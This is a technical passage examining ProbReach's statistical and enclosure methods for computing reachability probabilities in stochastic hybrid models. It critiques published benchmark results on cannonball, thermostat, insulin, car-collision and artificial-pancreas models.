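| Hoeffding | 0.000001 | 0.387235 to 0.397235 | 119,780 |
| Bayesian | 0.001 | 0.384350 to 0.394413 | 63,098 |
| Bayesian | 0.000001 | 0.388787 to 0.398787 | 63,352 |

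The width of a Hoeffding interval is 2ξ plus the fraction of undecided samples, unless the interval is cut off at 0 or 1. With δ = 0.001, the first interval is 0.000065 wider than the intended 0.01, so the solver failed to decide about eight of the 119,780 samples. With the smaller δ, it decided them all. The two bounding variables therefore barely reduced accuracy for this model.

The interval can be much wider for other models. With the goal −pt > 0, the solver may leave half of the samples undecided at every δ. The interval then stays at least 0.5 wide no matter how many samples the user draws, although the stated confidence is still correct. Sampling avoids the problem of having too many boxes, but it doesn't solve the lack of robustness.

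### A Bayesian interval that decides when to stop

Hoeffding's inequality fixes the number of samples in advance, regardless of their results. Shmarov's second method checks the evidence after each sample and stops when there is enough.

The Bayesian method treats the unknown probability as a random quantity and describes the user's initial beliefs about it with a Beta distribution. This is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. With α = β = 1 the curve is flat, so all probabilities are equally credible at first. After x successes in n samples, Bayes' theorem updates Beta(α, β) to the posterior distribution Beta(α + x, β + n − x).

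The exact number of successes x is unknown if some samples are undecided. But it is at least s, the number of proven successes, and at most u, the number of samples not proven to fail. More successes shift the posterior distribution towards 1, so the true posterior lies between the ones for s and u. The interval is

[(s + α)/(n + α + β) − ξ, (u + α)/(n + α + β) + ξ],

where the two fractions are the means of those posteriors. Write F_s and F_u for their distribution functions. The probability that the true posterior gives to values below the interval is at most F_s(lower end), and the probability it gives to values above is at most 1 − F_u(upper end). The interval therefore has a posterior probability of at least

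F_u(upper end) − F_s(lower end).

The program keeps sampling until this number reaches c. Shmarov proves that it eventually stops with probability 1.

In the cannonball runs, the Bayesian method needed 63,352 samples, while Hoeffding's needed 119,780. The Bayesian method needed fewer because it uses the variance. With this many samples, the posterior is close to a normal distribution with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n), and 99% of a normal distribution lies within 2.576 standard deviations of the mean. The method therefore needs about 6.63·p(1 − p)/ξ² samples, or about 63,300 when p = 0.393.

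Fewer samples are needed as the probability gets closer to 0 or 1. For intervals half as wide and a confidence of 0.999, Shmarov's runs took 412,977 samples when the probability was 0.393, 366,947 when it was 0.696 and 215,742 when it was 0.147. If the event is so rare that no sample reaches the goal, a run with a flat prior, ξ = 0.005 and c = 0.99 stops after about 720 samples and returns an interval from 0 to 0.0064.

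### What "99%" means in each case

Shmarov's pseudo-code labels c a "coverage probability" in both methods, but only the Hoeffding interval guarantees coverage. Coverage of 99% means that if the procedure were run many times on the same model, at least 99% of the intervals would contain the true probability, whatever that probability is. A posterior probability of 99% means that someone who accepts the prior distribution should be 99% sure, after seeing one particular set of samples, that the interval computed from them contains the true probability.

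An interval can have a high posterior probability even when its coverage is zero. Suppose an engineer expects an accident about once in a thousand runs and chooses the prior Beta(1, 999), with ξ = 0.005 and c = 0.99. The program then stops after a single sample. The interval is 0 to 0.006 if that run is safe and 0 to 0.007 if it ends in an accident. Either way, the interval's posterior probability is above 99%. If the true probability of an accident is 0.1, neither interval contains it, so the coverage is zero.

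A flat prior has only as much weight as two samples, so it makes no noticeable difference to the cannonball results, which use tens of thousands. It matters more for rare events, where the Bayesian method stops after the fewest samples. An engineer who has to defend a safety claim to someone with different prior beliefs is better off with Hoeffding's interval, which needs more samples but no prior.

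All eleven intervals that Shmarov reports for the two methods contain the exact probability. This suggests that the program works correctly, but it is weak evidence that the intervals achieve their stated confidence level. If the true coverage were only 90%, there would still be a 31% chance that all eleven were correct.

### Searching for the worst bounce factor

Both methods need a fixed value for every nondeterministic parameter. Shmarov searches for the value that gives the highest or lowest probability. If the tool instead divided the range of bounce factors into boxes and sampled the speeds for each one, the number of boxes would again grow exponentially.

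He uses the cross-entropy method, a random search that gradually concentrates on promising values. For the cannonball's highest probability, it works as follows:

1. Start with a normal distribution over the bounce factor K, centred on the middle of its range (0.7) and with a standard deviation of half the range's width (0.2).
2. Draw some values of K and compute a Bayesian confidence interval for each.
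3. Rank the values by the midpoints of their intervals and keep the best few.
4. Replace the mean and standard deviation with those of the values kept.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the variance is small enough or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

The method is named after a measure of the difference between two distributions, and the update in step 4 is designed to reduce that difference. Values drawn from outside the range of K don't count, so the program has to draw extra ones. In the first round about a third of the draws fall outside, so the program draws 15 values to get ten usable ones. A Beta distribution avoids the extra draws because it can be confined to the range.

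The table gives four of Shmarov's searches, each with a confidence of 0.99 and an interval width of 0.01. The exact maximum is 0.6962, at K = 0.9, and the exact minimum is 0.1473, at K = 0.5.

| Search | Values drawn | K found | Exact probability there | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, normal | 26 | 0.893 | 0.6868 | 0.6823 to 0.6924 |
| Maximum, normal | 51 | 0.884 | 0.6745 | 0.6720 to 0.6821 |
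| Minimum, normal | 26 | 0.504 | 0.1509 | 0.1446 to 0.1547 |
| Minimum, Beta | 20 | 0.522 | 0.1668 | 0.1622 to 0.1723 |

All four intervals contain the exact probability for the K that the search found, which is all that the method guarantees. Three of them don't contain the maximum or minimum the search was looking for. For example, 0.6924 is slightly too low to be an upper limit on the probability for all bounce factors. The enclosures computed earlier for the same model give a valid limit of 0.6970.

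Shmarov found it counter-intuitive that drawing more values gave a worse maximum. The stopping rule probably explains this. These searches stopped once the variance was at most 0.01, which is a standard deviation of 0.1, or a quarter of the range of K. They all ended after two rounds, so the result depended mostly on whether a draw landed near 0.9. Lowering the variance limit does not reliably help. With a limit of 0.000001, the Beta search for the minimum ran for four rounds and ended at K = 0.528, further from the true minimum than before. Shmarov suggests that a Beta distribution rarely produces values near the ends of the range, where both optima are in this model. Shmarov and Zuliani also warn that the search can settle on the wrong peak when the curve has several.

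Choosing the best of several intervals also weakens the stated confidence. A value of K can rank first because its true probability is high or because its samples happened to contain too many successes, so the chosen interval is more likely than the others to be too high. Of the 26 values in the first search, four were outside the range, leaving 22 intervals. If each has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only 80%. The pseudo-code chooses only among the 11 intervals of the final round, for which the chance is 90%. These are worst-case guarantees, and the actual confidence may be much closer to 99%. Running the sampler just once more for the chosen K, with new samples, gives an interval that the selection can't have biased.

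Ellen, Gerwinn and Fränzle (2015), in *Statistical model checking for stochastic hybrid systems involving nondeterminism over continuous domains*, treat the choice of nondeterministic values as part of the statistical problem. Their method works with the kind of logic SiSAT uses and computes optimistic and pessimistic bounds on the probability. Its confidence statements also cover the best choice of those values. The cross-entropy search lacks this guarantee, but Ellen et al.'s method does not handle differential equations.

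### Evenly spread samples

Later work at Newcastle tried to reduce the number of samples. Quasi-Monte Carlo replaces random draws with a fixed sequence of points, such as the Sobol sequence, that covers the parameter space more evenly. For example, when speed is the only random parameter, a ball launched at 45 degrees with a bounce factor of 0.7 reaches 100 metres for the fastest 41.5% of speeds. If we divide the distribution of speeds into 10,000 equally likely slices and test one speed from each, only the slice that contains the threshold can be counted wrongly, so the error is at most 0.0001. With 10,000 random speeds, the typical error is 0.005.

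The standard guarantee for such sequences is the Koksma–Hlawka inequality:

error ≤ (variation of the function) × (discrepancy of the points).

The variation measures how much the function fluctuates, and the discrepancy measures how unevenly the points are spread. Vasileva (2020), in *An evaluation of approximate probabilistic reachability techniques for stochastic parametric hybrid systems*, rejects the inequality as a practical tool because both factors are hard to compute. The inequality has a more basic problem for reachability, where the function to integrate is 1 inside the goal set and 0 outside. With two or more parameters, this function's variation, in the sense the inequality requires, is infinite unless the edges of the goal set run parallel to the axes. When the variation is infinite, the inequality gives no limit on the error, and the fast convergence seen with one parameter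 is no longer guaranteed.

Randomising the sequence lets the program estimate the error from the results. The program adds the same random shift to every point and wraps any point that leaves the unit cube around to the opposite side. The shifted points are still evenly spread, and the average over them is an unbiased estimate. Vasileva and Zuliani use ten independent shifts in *An Evaluation of Estimation Techniques for Probabilistic Verification*. The spread of the ten averages indicates the error, and a normal approximation converts this spread into a confidence interval.

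Unlike Hoeffding's interval, this one is only approximate, and ten averages are few for a normal approximation. Vasileva and Zuliani's formulas use the normal value, which for a 99% interval is 2.58 estimated standard errors on each side. The usual correction for so few averages would raise this to 3.25, widening the interval by about a quarter.

Probabilities near 0 or 1 cause another problem. If no sample reaches the goal, the measured standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. Vasileva and Zuliani replace the zero with 1/n², where n is the number of samples, but this value is far too small to reflect the real uncertainty. If none of 100 samples reaches the goal, the 99% interval ends at about 0.00003, even though a true probability of 0.03 would give the same result in almost 5% of sets of 100 random samples.

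They recommend this modified interval because it needs few samples. For a true probability of 0.005, a width of 0.01 and a confidence of 0.9999, it took 1,078 samples, compared with 2,662 for an older method based on the arcsine function and 4,440 for the Bayesian interval. The ordinary normal formula for independent samples requires about 3,000 at this probability, so the reduction below that must come from either the even spread of the points or stopping while the estimate was still too low. The second explanation is plausible, since Vasileva and Zuliani observe that the interval tends to underestimate the probability and often has the true value near its upper end. The interval contained the true value in their tests with known probabilities between 0.001 and 0.01, but verifying a confidence of 99.99% would take tens of thousands of repeated runs.

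The case for evenly spread points is stronger than the case for the modified interval. Vasileva and Zuliani found that, on the hybrid models, quasi-Monte Carlo generally had a smaller error than ordinary Monte Carlo, and its error fluctuated less. But they are too harsh in calling ordinary Monte Carlo "misleading and defective", partly because its error reached 0.005 with close to 10,000 samples. If the probability is around one half, theory predicts a standard deviation of about that size.

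### Estimating the whole curve with a Gaussian process

The cross-entropy search finds one point on the curve that relates the probability to the nondeterministic parameters. Estimating the curve at 40 bounce factors, with a separate interval 0.01 wide for each, would take about 2.5 million samples. Vasileva reduces this number by assuming the curve is smooth, so samples taken at one value also help estimate the probability at nearby values.

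Her tool is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. The user specifies how strongly the values at two points should be related. Vasileva uses the covariance

a²·exp(−r²/(2λ²)),

where r is the distance between the points, a sets the typical height of the function's variations and λ sets the distance over which it varies. Each observation is only a 0 or a 1, depending on whether a sampled run reached the goal. The method therefore models a hidden smooth function, converts its values into probabilities between 0 and 1, and uses an approximation called expectation propagation to fit it to the observations. The output is an estimated curve with a band of uncertainty around it.

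Vasileva reports that, depending on the confidence level, the Gaussian process needed 3 to 135 times fewer samples and 2 to 56 times less processor time than standard statistical methods, and that its intervals were on average 2 to 67 times narrower.

The band is reliable only if its assumptions hold, including that the reachability probability is a smooth function of the nondeterministic parameters. Vasileva proves this smoothness, but for a narrower class of models than Shmarov's. In her definition, the nondeterministic parameters affect only the distributions of the random ones, for example by setting an unknown mean, and not the flows, jumps or resets, so they change the weights but not the goal set. The cannonball with random speed can be rewritten in this form, because its landing distance depends on the speed multiplied by √(1 + K²), which is a normal variable whose mean and standard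 deviation vary smoothly with K. The version with a fixed speed can't be rewritten this way. Its probability has a jump, and a smooth curve through the jump would be wrong on both sides of it.

Smoothness also doesn't limit how quickly the probability can change. A smooth curve can have a narrow peak between two sampled points, and the band will cover it only if λ is small enough to allow for one. Vasileva's plots show how much λ matters. With a = λ = 1, the method follows a test function well over a range from 0 to 10, but over a range from 0 to 0.4 the band becomes almost flat despite the data. The covariance implies a correlation of 0.92 between the two ends of the shorter range, so a large change between them is unlikely under the model. The cannonball's bounce factors also span a range of width 0.4, and its probability rises from 0.147 to 0.696. Users can choose a and λ to maximize the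 likelihood of the observed data, but this search can get stuck at a poor solution, especially when there is little data.

Vasileva also combines the two approaches by fitting a Gaussian process to probability enclosures from the exact algorithm instead of to random outcomes. The enclosures are certain for the parameter values they cover. Between those values, the fitted curve depends on the choice of covariance, so an engineer can use it to decide where to compute the next enclosure but not to prove that the probability stays below a limit.

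## How ProbReach performed against simulation

Shmarov and Zuliani tested the first version of ProbReach against ordinary simulation in MATLAB. In most of the tests, ProbReach returned a much narrower interval in much less time, and they concluded that it can be as fast as sampling and is very efficient for rare events. ProbReach is faster for models with one random parameter and simple equations. Elsewhere, they overestimated how much computing time simulation needs, and several of ProbReach's published intervals don't contain the correct probability.

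### One random parameter and simple equations

The first model is a ball launched at 45 degrees with a normally distributed speed of mean 20. It loses a tenth of its speed at each bounce, and the goal is to reach 100 metres from the start within a given number of bounces. The second is the thermostat with two modes, checked at three times. A four-mode version of the thermostat waits 0.1 time units before each switch. All the experiments ran on a 2.9 GHz Intel Xeon machine, and the running times below are for a single core.

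For each case the simulation drew 230 billion samples. This is the number that Hoeffding's bound gives for an interval 0.00001 wide with a confidence of 99.999%. (Shmarov and Zuliani used the one-sided form of the bound, which guarantees only 99.998% here.)

| Model | ProbReach's enclosure | ProbReach | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, no bounce | 0.0000821757 to 0.0000821762 | 64 s | 16,455 s |
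| Ball, 1 bounce | 0.1379483631 to 0.1379483641 | 192 s | 19,646 s |
| Ball, 2 bounces | 0.5086896050 to 0.5086896061 | 927 s | 21,197 s |
| Ball, 3 bounces | 0.7387674005 to 0.7387674013 | 3,806 s | 20,975 s |
| Two-mode thermostat, time 0.6 | 0.0066784445 to 0.0066784456 | 71 s | 31,822 s |
| Two-mode thermostat, time 1.8 | 0.0026170599 to 0.0026170609 | 213 s | 33,287 s |
| Two-mode thermostat, time 2.4 | 0.0015794358 to 0.0015794368 | 364 s | 33,772 s |
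| Four-mode thermostat, time 0.6 | 0 to 0.0000000000855 | 52 s | 32,883 s |
| Four-mode thermostat, time 1.7 | 0.0000000943986 to 0.0000000951948 | 268 s | 33,015 s |
| Four-mode thermostat, time 1.8 | 0.0039559433 to 0.0039559442 | 578 s | 33,354 s |

ProbReach was between 5 and 630 times faster than simulation, and its intervals were about 10,000 times narrower. Each simulation run took only about a tenth of a microsecond, so the simulations presumably used closed-form solutions instead of solving the differential equations step by step. At that speed, a simulation would need about 25,000 years to match the width of ProbReach's interval for one bounce.

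Random sampling is a weak baseline for these problems. When a ball's speed is the only random parameter, a single threshold speed separates failure from success, and an engineer could find it by repeated halving, simulating one speed at each step. About 35 simulations would give the probability to nine decimal places. This method gives no guarantee, and it works only if the engineer knows there is just one threshold. But it shows that most of ProbReach's speed advantage here comes from the problem having only one random parameter.

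The controlled ball is a harder test because each simulation took about half a second. A ball falls from a random height of around 9 metres onto a platform with a spring and a damper, and the goal is for it to rebound to at least 7 metres. ProbReach enclosed the probability between 0.199 and 0.207 in 70 seconds, while simulation took 50,528 seconds to produce an interval 0.01 wide. ProbReach then narrowed its interval to a width of 0.0000000003 in 8,332 seconds. The interval became about 27 million times narrower for 119 times the computing time, a far better rate than any sampling method achieves.

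### Enclosures that miss the exact value

The ball's probabilities are easy to check by hand. After k bounces it has covered v²/9.8 × (1 + 0.81 + … + 0.81^k) metres, so to reach the goal with one bounce it needs a speed of at least 23.269 m/s. The appendix gives the speed a variance of 1, which would make the probability about 0.0005, but the published figure is 0.138. A standard deviation of 3 gives 0.13795 and reproduces the other three results to at least four decimal places, so the appendix must be wrong. Shmarov and Zuliani's longer 2014 paper has the same misprint for the ball.

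With the correct standard deviation, the enclosure for no bounces agrees with the exact value, but the other three enclosures don't. The thermostat also has a closed form, and its enclosures for times 0.6 and 1.8 don't agree with the exact values either.

| Case | Exact probability | ProbReach | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 1 bounce | 0.1379456 | 0.1379484 | 0.1379449 |
| Ball, 2 bounces | 0.5086952 | 0.5086896 | 0.5086939 |
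| Ball, 3 bounces | 0.7387691 | 0.7387674 | 0.7387684 |
| Thermostat, time 0.6 | 0.0066795 | 0.0066784 | 0.0066795 |
| Thermostat, time 1.8 | 0.0026167 | 0.0026171 | 0.0026166 |

The misses are at most 0.000006, but the intervals are only a billionth wide and are supposed to be certain. So the one wrong digit in the thesis's cannonball result was not an isolated error.

Shmarov and Zuliani could have caught this from their own simulations. For the thermostat at time 0.6, the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) is 0.00000017, and the simulated value lies six standard errors above the enclosure. The gap is also at least four standard errors for the ball with one and two bounces, the two-mode thermostat at time 1.8 and the four-mode thermostat at time 1.8. If the enclosures were right, chance would produce a gap of at least four standard errors about once in 16,000 comparisons. But Shmarov and Zuliani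 compared the enclosures with Hoeffding intervals that extend 0.000005 to either side of the estimate, which are wide enough to hide the disagreement.

The cause is unclear. With one bounce, the lower limit is too high, so the tool must have counted some speeds that fall short as reaching the goal. With two or three bounces, it must have excluded some speeds that do reach it. An error of less than half a millimetre in the landing distance would explain each miss. A solver tolerance of 0.001 could be expected to produce an error of about that size, but the tolerance should never affect an "unsat" answer, and the verdicts depend only on those answers. The errors don't matter to a user who needs three decimal places, but a result quoted to nine would include wrong digits.

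### How many samples a rare event needs

The four-mode thermostat at time 1.7 reaches its goal with a probability of about 9.4 × 10⁻⁸. Shmarov and Zuliani point out that simulation would need 2.3 × 10¹⁹ samples to produce a confidence interval one billionth wide, while ProbReach took 268 seconds.

The sample count comes from Hoeffding's bound, which ignores how little the outcomes of a rare event vary. If ξ is half the width of the interval, the normal approximation, which takes this into account, gives

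n = z²·p(1 − p)/ξ²,

where z is 4.417 for a confidence of 99.999%. With p = 9.44 × 10⁻⁸ and ξ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, n is about 7.4 × 10¹², three million times fewer than the published figure. The approximation is safe, because that many runs would contain about 700,000 hits. It does require a rough idea of p beforehand, which a pilot run can supply.

At the measured 0.14 microseconds per run, 7.4 × 10¹² samples would take 12 days, while the published number of samples would take about 100,000 years. ProbReach is still about 4,000 times faster than the 12-day simulation, so a much weaker form of the claim about rare events holds for this model.

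The same correction narrows the interval for the completed simulation. That simulation had 21,732 hits, enough for a 99.999% interval that extends 0.0000000028 either side of the estimate. Shmarov and Zuliani reported an interval from 0 to 0.0000051 and called it relatively large, but nearly all of that width came from the formula used to calculate it.

### The insulin model

In the insulin-glucose model, eight differential equations describe how a diabetic patient's body handles glucose after a meal. When blood glucose reaches 10, a monitor triggers a pump to deliver more insulin. One starting value, which governs how insulin affects the body's own glucose production, is random. The goal is for glucose to return to normal within 60 minutes of the pump starting.

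ProbReach was much slower here, even with one random parameter:

| Enclosure | Width | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|
| 0.994589 to 0.999917 | 0.0053 | 2,805,634 s |
| 0.999107 to 0.999917 | 0.00081 | 3,326,581 s |
| 0.999657 to 0.999712 | 0.000055 | 3,498,765 s |

ProbReach took 32 days of computing to produce the result in the first line, or 46 hours with the parallel version. Simulation produced an interval of similar width in 58,069 seconds (about 16 hours). With a Bayesian stopping rule of the kind ProbReach later adopted, the simulation could have stopped after a little over 700 runs, or about seven minutes, if every run succeeded.

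Shmarov and Zuliani concede that simulation was faster in the two cases they ran. They argue that ProbReach wins at higher precision, because an interval 0.0001 wide with 99.9% confidence would need 1.38 billion samples and 2.3 billion seconds. Both numbers are too high. Their own simulations took 0.6 seconds per run, and 2.3 billion seconds implies 1.7. The sample count again comes from Hoeffding's bound, although the probability of failure is only about 0.0003. The variance formula gives

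n = 3.29² × 0.00032 / 0.00005² ≈ 1.4 million,

or about 830,000 seconds. That is a quarter of ProbReach's time, so at this width the advantage belongs to simulation. The result doesn't depend much on the exact failure rate. With 0.00044, the rate in the larger simulation, the cost rises to 1.1 million seconds.

ProbReach's last interval was 0.000055 wide, which is narrower than 0.0001. Simulation would need between 2.7 and 3.8 million seconds to match that width, depending on which failure rate is right, so the two methods take roughly the same time there. ProbReach should be faster for narrower intervals, since going from the second line of the table to the third added only 5% to its running time, while simulation needs a hundred times as many runs for each extra decimal place.

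The success fractions in the simulation rows of this part of the published table are also wrong. The table gives 0.99727 and 0.99853, which are the midpoints of confidence intervals cut off at 1. The lower ends of those intervals imply that the real fractions are 0.99953 and 0.99956. The second corresponds to about 162 failures in 368,416 runs, while the narrowest enclosure allows an average of at most 126. This difference of three standard deviations is suspicious, but it could come from numerical error in the simulator as easily as from ProbReach.

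### Starvation, prostate cancer and a car collision

Shmarov and Zuliani's longer 2014 paper has three more models:

- In the starvation model, a fasting person burns fat, muscle and ketones, and the question is whether muscle mass falls by 40% within 25 days.
- In the cancer model, a patient alternates between taking a hormone treatment and pausing it, and the question is whether the cancer relapses within 100 days.
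- In the traffic model, one car overtakes another, pulls in ahead of it and brakes hard. The second driver reacts after a second and brakes with a random force.

| Model | Enclosure | ProbReach, 24 cores | Simulated interval | Simulation, 1 core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starvation | 0.92455 to 0.92524 | 23 s | 0.9193 to 0.9294 | 2,868 s |
| Prostate cancer | 0.47380 to 0.47442 | 737 s | 0.4648 to 0.4849 | 5,700 s |
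| Car collision | 0.50639 to 0.50723 | 1,869 s | 0.4966 to 0.5067 | 32,201 s |

The two time columns aren't directly comparable because ProbReach's times seem to be elapsed times on 24 cores, which made it 8 to 10 times faster in the other paper. On one core, ProbReach would probably have taken about 6,600 seconds on the cancer model, slightly longer than the simulation, though its interval was 33 times narrower. It would still have been faster on the other two models.

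Adding a nondeterministic parameter to the cancer model raised ProbReach's running time to 89,925 seconds. The simulation was run at 20 evenly spaced values of that parameter and took 12,309 seconds, but it gives no information about the values in between.

Shmarov and Zuliani incorrectly write that every simulated interval covers the corresponding enclosure, and they take this as confirmation that the program is correct. For the car collision, the two only overlap, because the simulated interval ends at 0.50663 and the enclosure ends at 0.50723. The simulated estimate, 0.5016, is 2.9 standard errors below the enclosure. If the enclosure were right, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 260 tries.

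This model can also be solved by hand. The first car pulls in 22.24 metres ahead at 16.67 metres per second and needs another 34.74 metres to stop. The second car travels 11.12 metres before its driver reacts and then 61.83/a metres while braking at a metres per second squared. They collide if a is at most 1.3483. The paper gives the braking force a mean of 1.35 and a spread of 0.01. If 0.01 is the variance, the probability of a collision is 0.493 and that of no collision is 0.507. ProbReach's enclosure contains 0.507, so it appears to bound the probability that the cars do not collide. The simulated estimate does not match either probability well.

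The cancer figures may be reversed too. The text defines relapse as a tumour variable y reaching 1 or more, but the goal in the printed model file is y ≤ 1, which would make 0.474 the probability of avoiding a relapse. A solver's guarantees don't cover mistakes like these, and in a safety case they would matter more than an error in the sixth decimal place.

### More parameters

Shmarov's thesis compares ProbReach's two methods on a 32-core machine. The statistical method searched for the highest and lowest probabilities with 99% confidence. It used intervals about 0.01 wide, or up to 0.1 wide for the psoriasis model. The times below are total CPU times for both searches.

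| Model | Random parameters | Nondeterministic parameters | Enclosures | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving target | 1 | 1 | 9 s | 2,065 s |
| Braking car | 1 | 1 | 30,018 s | 4,606 s |
| Collision, basic | 1 | 1 | 240 to 21,420 s | 53,412 s |
| Collision, extended | 2 | 1 | 1,080 to 128,220 s | 93,557 s |
| Collision, advanced | 2 | 2 | 119,074 to 225,863 s | 37,409 s |
| Psoriasis treatment | 1 | 1 | 251,380 s | 61,191 s |
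| Anaesthesia | 4 | 0 | 80,823 s | 407 s |

The ranges for the collision models come from different precision settings. In the basic model, ProbReach took 240 seconds to compute seven wide enclosures and 21,420 seconds to compute 1,349 enclosures, each at most 0.01 wide. In the extended model, making δ ten times smaller narrowed the enclosures almost threefold but multiplied the running time by about 120.

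Sampling is faster for the braking car and the psoriasis model, but it also delivers less. The enclosures bound the probability for every value of the nondeterministic parameter, while each search returns an interval for one value, which may not be the best one. For the braking car, the search for the lowest probability stopped at a deceleration of 5.70, although the minimum is at 6. (The thesis describes this as the probability of stopping within 400 metres, but it falls as the brakes get stronger, so it must be the probability of failing to stop in time.)

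In the psoriasis model, ultraviolet light kills skin cells over five treatment cycles. The light's strength is random, and the strength of the diseased stem cells is nondeterministic. The enclosures show that the probability of relapse rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 over the range of stem-cell strengths. That curve is more useful to a doctor than two extreme values and probably justifies four times the computing time.

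ProbReach failed to compute a narrow enough enclosure for the anaesthesia model. In this model, the rate at which a patient receives the drug changes by a random amount at the start and then every 15 minutes, four times in all, and ProbReach has to bound the probability that a drug concentration leaves its safe range within an hour. It ran for 360 hours and used almost 10 gigabytes of memory without reaching a width of 0.01. When Shmarov relaxed the target to 0.05, it returned an enclosure from 0.0098 to 0.0423. Sampling took one two-hundredth of the time and gave an interval a third as wide, from 0.0138 to 0.0238.

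Shmarov then let ten of the model's constants vary within small ranges, which only the statistical method could handle. The lowest probability it found had a confidence interval from 0 to 0.0057, and the highest had one from 0.2076 to 0.2176. Shmarov concludes that the probability ranges at least from 0 to 0.2176. The two intervals support only the claim that it ranges at least from 0.0057 to 0.2076, because the true values could lie at the inner ends. Even so, small errors in the constants can change the probability by far more than the width of any interval computed for fixed constants.

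According to Shmarov, enclosures can be faster with one or two parameters, but sampling becomes clearly faster as the number grows. The difficulty of the equations also matters. The insulin model has only one parameter, but the solver takes so long to enclose its eight equations that simulation is faster at any interval width above about 0.00005. Enclosures are the better choice when there are few parameters and the equations are easy for the solver, or when a user needs more precision than sampling can practically provide.

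All of these comparisons come from ProbReach's developers, and no outside group seems to have repeated them. The closest thing to an independent check is the yearly friendly competition for verification tools, where ProbReach's only benchmark result dates from 2020. *ARCH-COMP21 Stochastic Models* (Abate, 2021) reports that it took part in 2021. *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Abate, Blom and colleagues, 2023) lists it as a participant again but gives no further benchmark result for it. Both of ProbReach's developers co-wrote that report. The organisers also describe the field as too young for a real contest and concentrate on collecting small examples that every tool can run.

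## Choosing a controller by its probability of failure

So far, we have used ProbReach to calculate how likely a machine with a fixed design is to fail. An engineer can also ask which design is least likely to fail. *Automated Synthesis of Safe and Robust PID Controllers for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Shmarov, Paoletti and colleagues, 2017) treats a controller's settings as nondeterministic parameters and the disturbances it will face as random ones. Each choice of settings k then has a probability Pr(k) of reaching an unsafe state, and the aim is to find the k with the lowest Pr(k).

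They apply this to PID controllers, which are common in industry. Such a controller measures the error e, the gap between the desired value and the actual one, and computes its output as

u(t) = K_p·e(t) + K_i·∫e + K_d·de/dt.

The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. The constants K_p, K_i and K_d, called gains, are the settings to choose.

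In principle, probability enclosures can solve this problem with an absolute guarantee. Suppose ProbReach has covered all the possible gains with boxes and found an enclosure at most ε wide for the failure probability in each box. The engineer picks the box whose enclosure has the lowest midpoint, m, and uses the gains at the centre of that box. Shmarov and colleagues prove that the resulting failure probability is less than 1.5ε above the true minimum, but a tighter bound of ε also holds. The chosen gains fail with probability at most m + ε/2, and no gains can fail with probability below m − ε/2, because every enclosure is at most ε wide and has a midpoint of at least m.

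The main example has three gains and five random disturbances. These eight parameters are too many for enclosures, so the example uses sampling and the cross-entropy search.

### The artificial pancreas

People with type 1 diabetes don't produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas is a glucose sensor and an insulin pump connected by a control algorithm. Commercial systems in 2017 adjusted the low background dose automatically, but patients still had to announce meals. The study's goal was a controller that could handle unannounced meals.

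The patient is a set of eight differential equations by Roman Hovorka and others. Two variables track glucose in the body, two track injected insulin on its way to the blood, one is the insulin concentration in the blood, and three describe insulin's effects on glucose. The simulated day has three meals, so the hybrid system has three modes and two jumps. Five quantities are random and normally distributed:

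- the carbohydrate in breakfast, lunch and dinner, with means of 40, 90 and 60 grams and a standard deviation of 10 grams,
- the two gaps between meals, each with a mean of 300 minutes and a standard deviation of 10 minutes.

A healthy glucose level is roughly 4 to 10 mmol/L. Low glucose is more dangerous than high glucose, which is unavoidable for a while after a meal, so a day counts as unsafe if glucose ever falls below 4 or rises above 16. The controller aims for 6.11.

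They also wanted glucose to stay close to this target, so for three of the four searches they added limits on ∫e² and ∫t²e², which grow when glucose stays far from it. A day that exceeds either limit also counts as a failure. ProbReach's input format has no integrals, so Shmarov added a differential equation for each one.

Each search took 26 to 44 hours of processor time. The table compares the results with a pump that gives only the constant background dose.

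| Controller | Probability of failure (99% confidence) | Largest safe first meal |
|---|---|---|
| Background dose only | 0.973 to 1 | 69.4 g |
| Searched for safety only | 0.196 to 0.247 | 88.0 g |
| Safety and loose performance limits | 0.313 to 0.364 | 87.6 g |
| Safety and tighter limits | 0.651 to 0.702 | 88.2 g |
| Safety and the tightest limits | 0.971 to 1 | 88.2 g |

With more samples, Shmarov later narrowed the interval for the safety-only controller's failure probability to between 0.207 and 0.218. About one day in five is therefore still unsafe for the model patient, and the phrase "provably safe" in the paper's introduction is too strong. The unsafe periods are short, though. In 1,000 ordinary simulations of each controller, glucose was outside the safe range for at most 0.45% of the time on average with any of the four PID controllers, or six and a half minutes a day, compared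 with 24% of the time with the background dose alone. Glucose never fell below 4 on any simulated day.

The last row of the table shows a danger of combining several requirements in one probability. In the simulations, all four PID controllers left the safe glucose range on only 17 to 22% of days. The controller with the tightest limits seems as bad as no controller because it also broke the performance limits every time. An engineer who had only the intervals would reject it for the wrong reason. Computing separate probabilities for low glucose, high glucose and poor performance would avoid this.

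### Did the search find the best gains?

As in the cannonball searches, the confidence intervals apply only to the gains the search returned. There are two signs that other gains would do better.

The safety-only controller leaves the safe range with a probability of about 0.21, so simulating 1,000 days should give a result within a percentage point or two of 21%. A result of 17% would be about three standard errors too low. The 17% result therefore probably came from one of the other three controllers, even though those also had to meet performance limits.

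The other sign comes from a test day in Shmarov's thesis, with meals of 50, 100 and 70 grams. Glucose rose above 16 with the safety-only controller, but not with the one that had loose performance limits. A third controller, designed for three meals averaging 60 grams each, also kept glucose in the safe range.

The low precision of the search may explain this. To save time, the program compared gains using intervals 0.1 wide, which are too wide to distinguish a controller that fails 17% of the time from one that fails 21% of the time. It computed narrower intervals only for the controller it selected.

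### The largest disturbance a controller can take

For the last column of the table, the gains are fixed, the disturbance is the nondeterministic parameter, and the task is to find the largest disturbance for which the probability of failure stays at or below a chosen limit p. Sampling can't solve this problem, so Shmarov and colleagues use enclosures. A box of disturbances is acceptable if the upper end of its enclosure is at most p. The method rejects boxes that it can't decide, so it can underestimate the largest safe disturbance, but in theory it never overestimates it.

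The pancreas experiment set p to 0 and considered only the first meal, with no random parameters and no jumps. ProbReach had to prove that no meal up to the stated size takes glucose outside the safe range within 12 hours. This took 39 to 65 minutes of processor time per controller.

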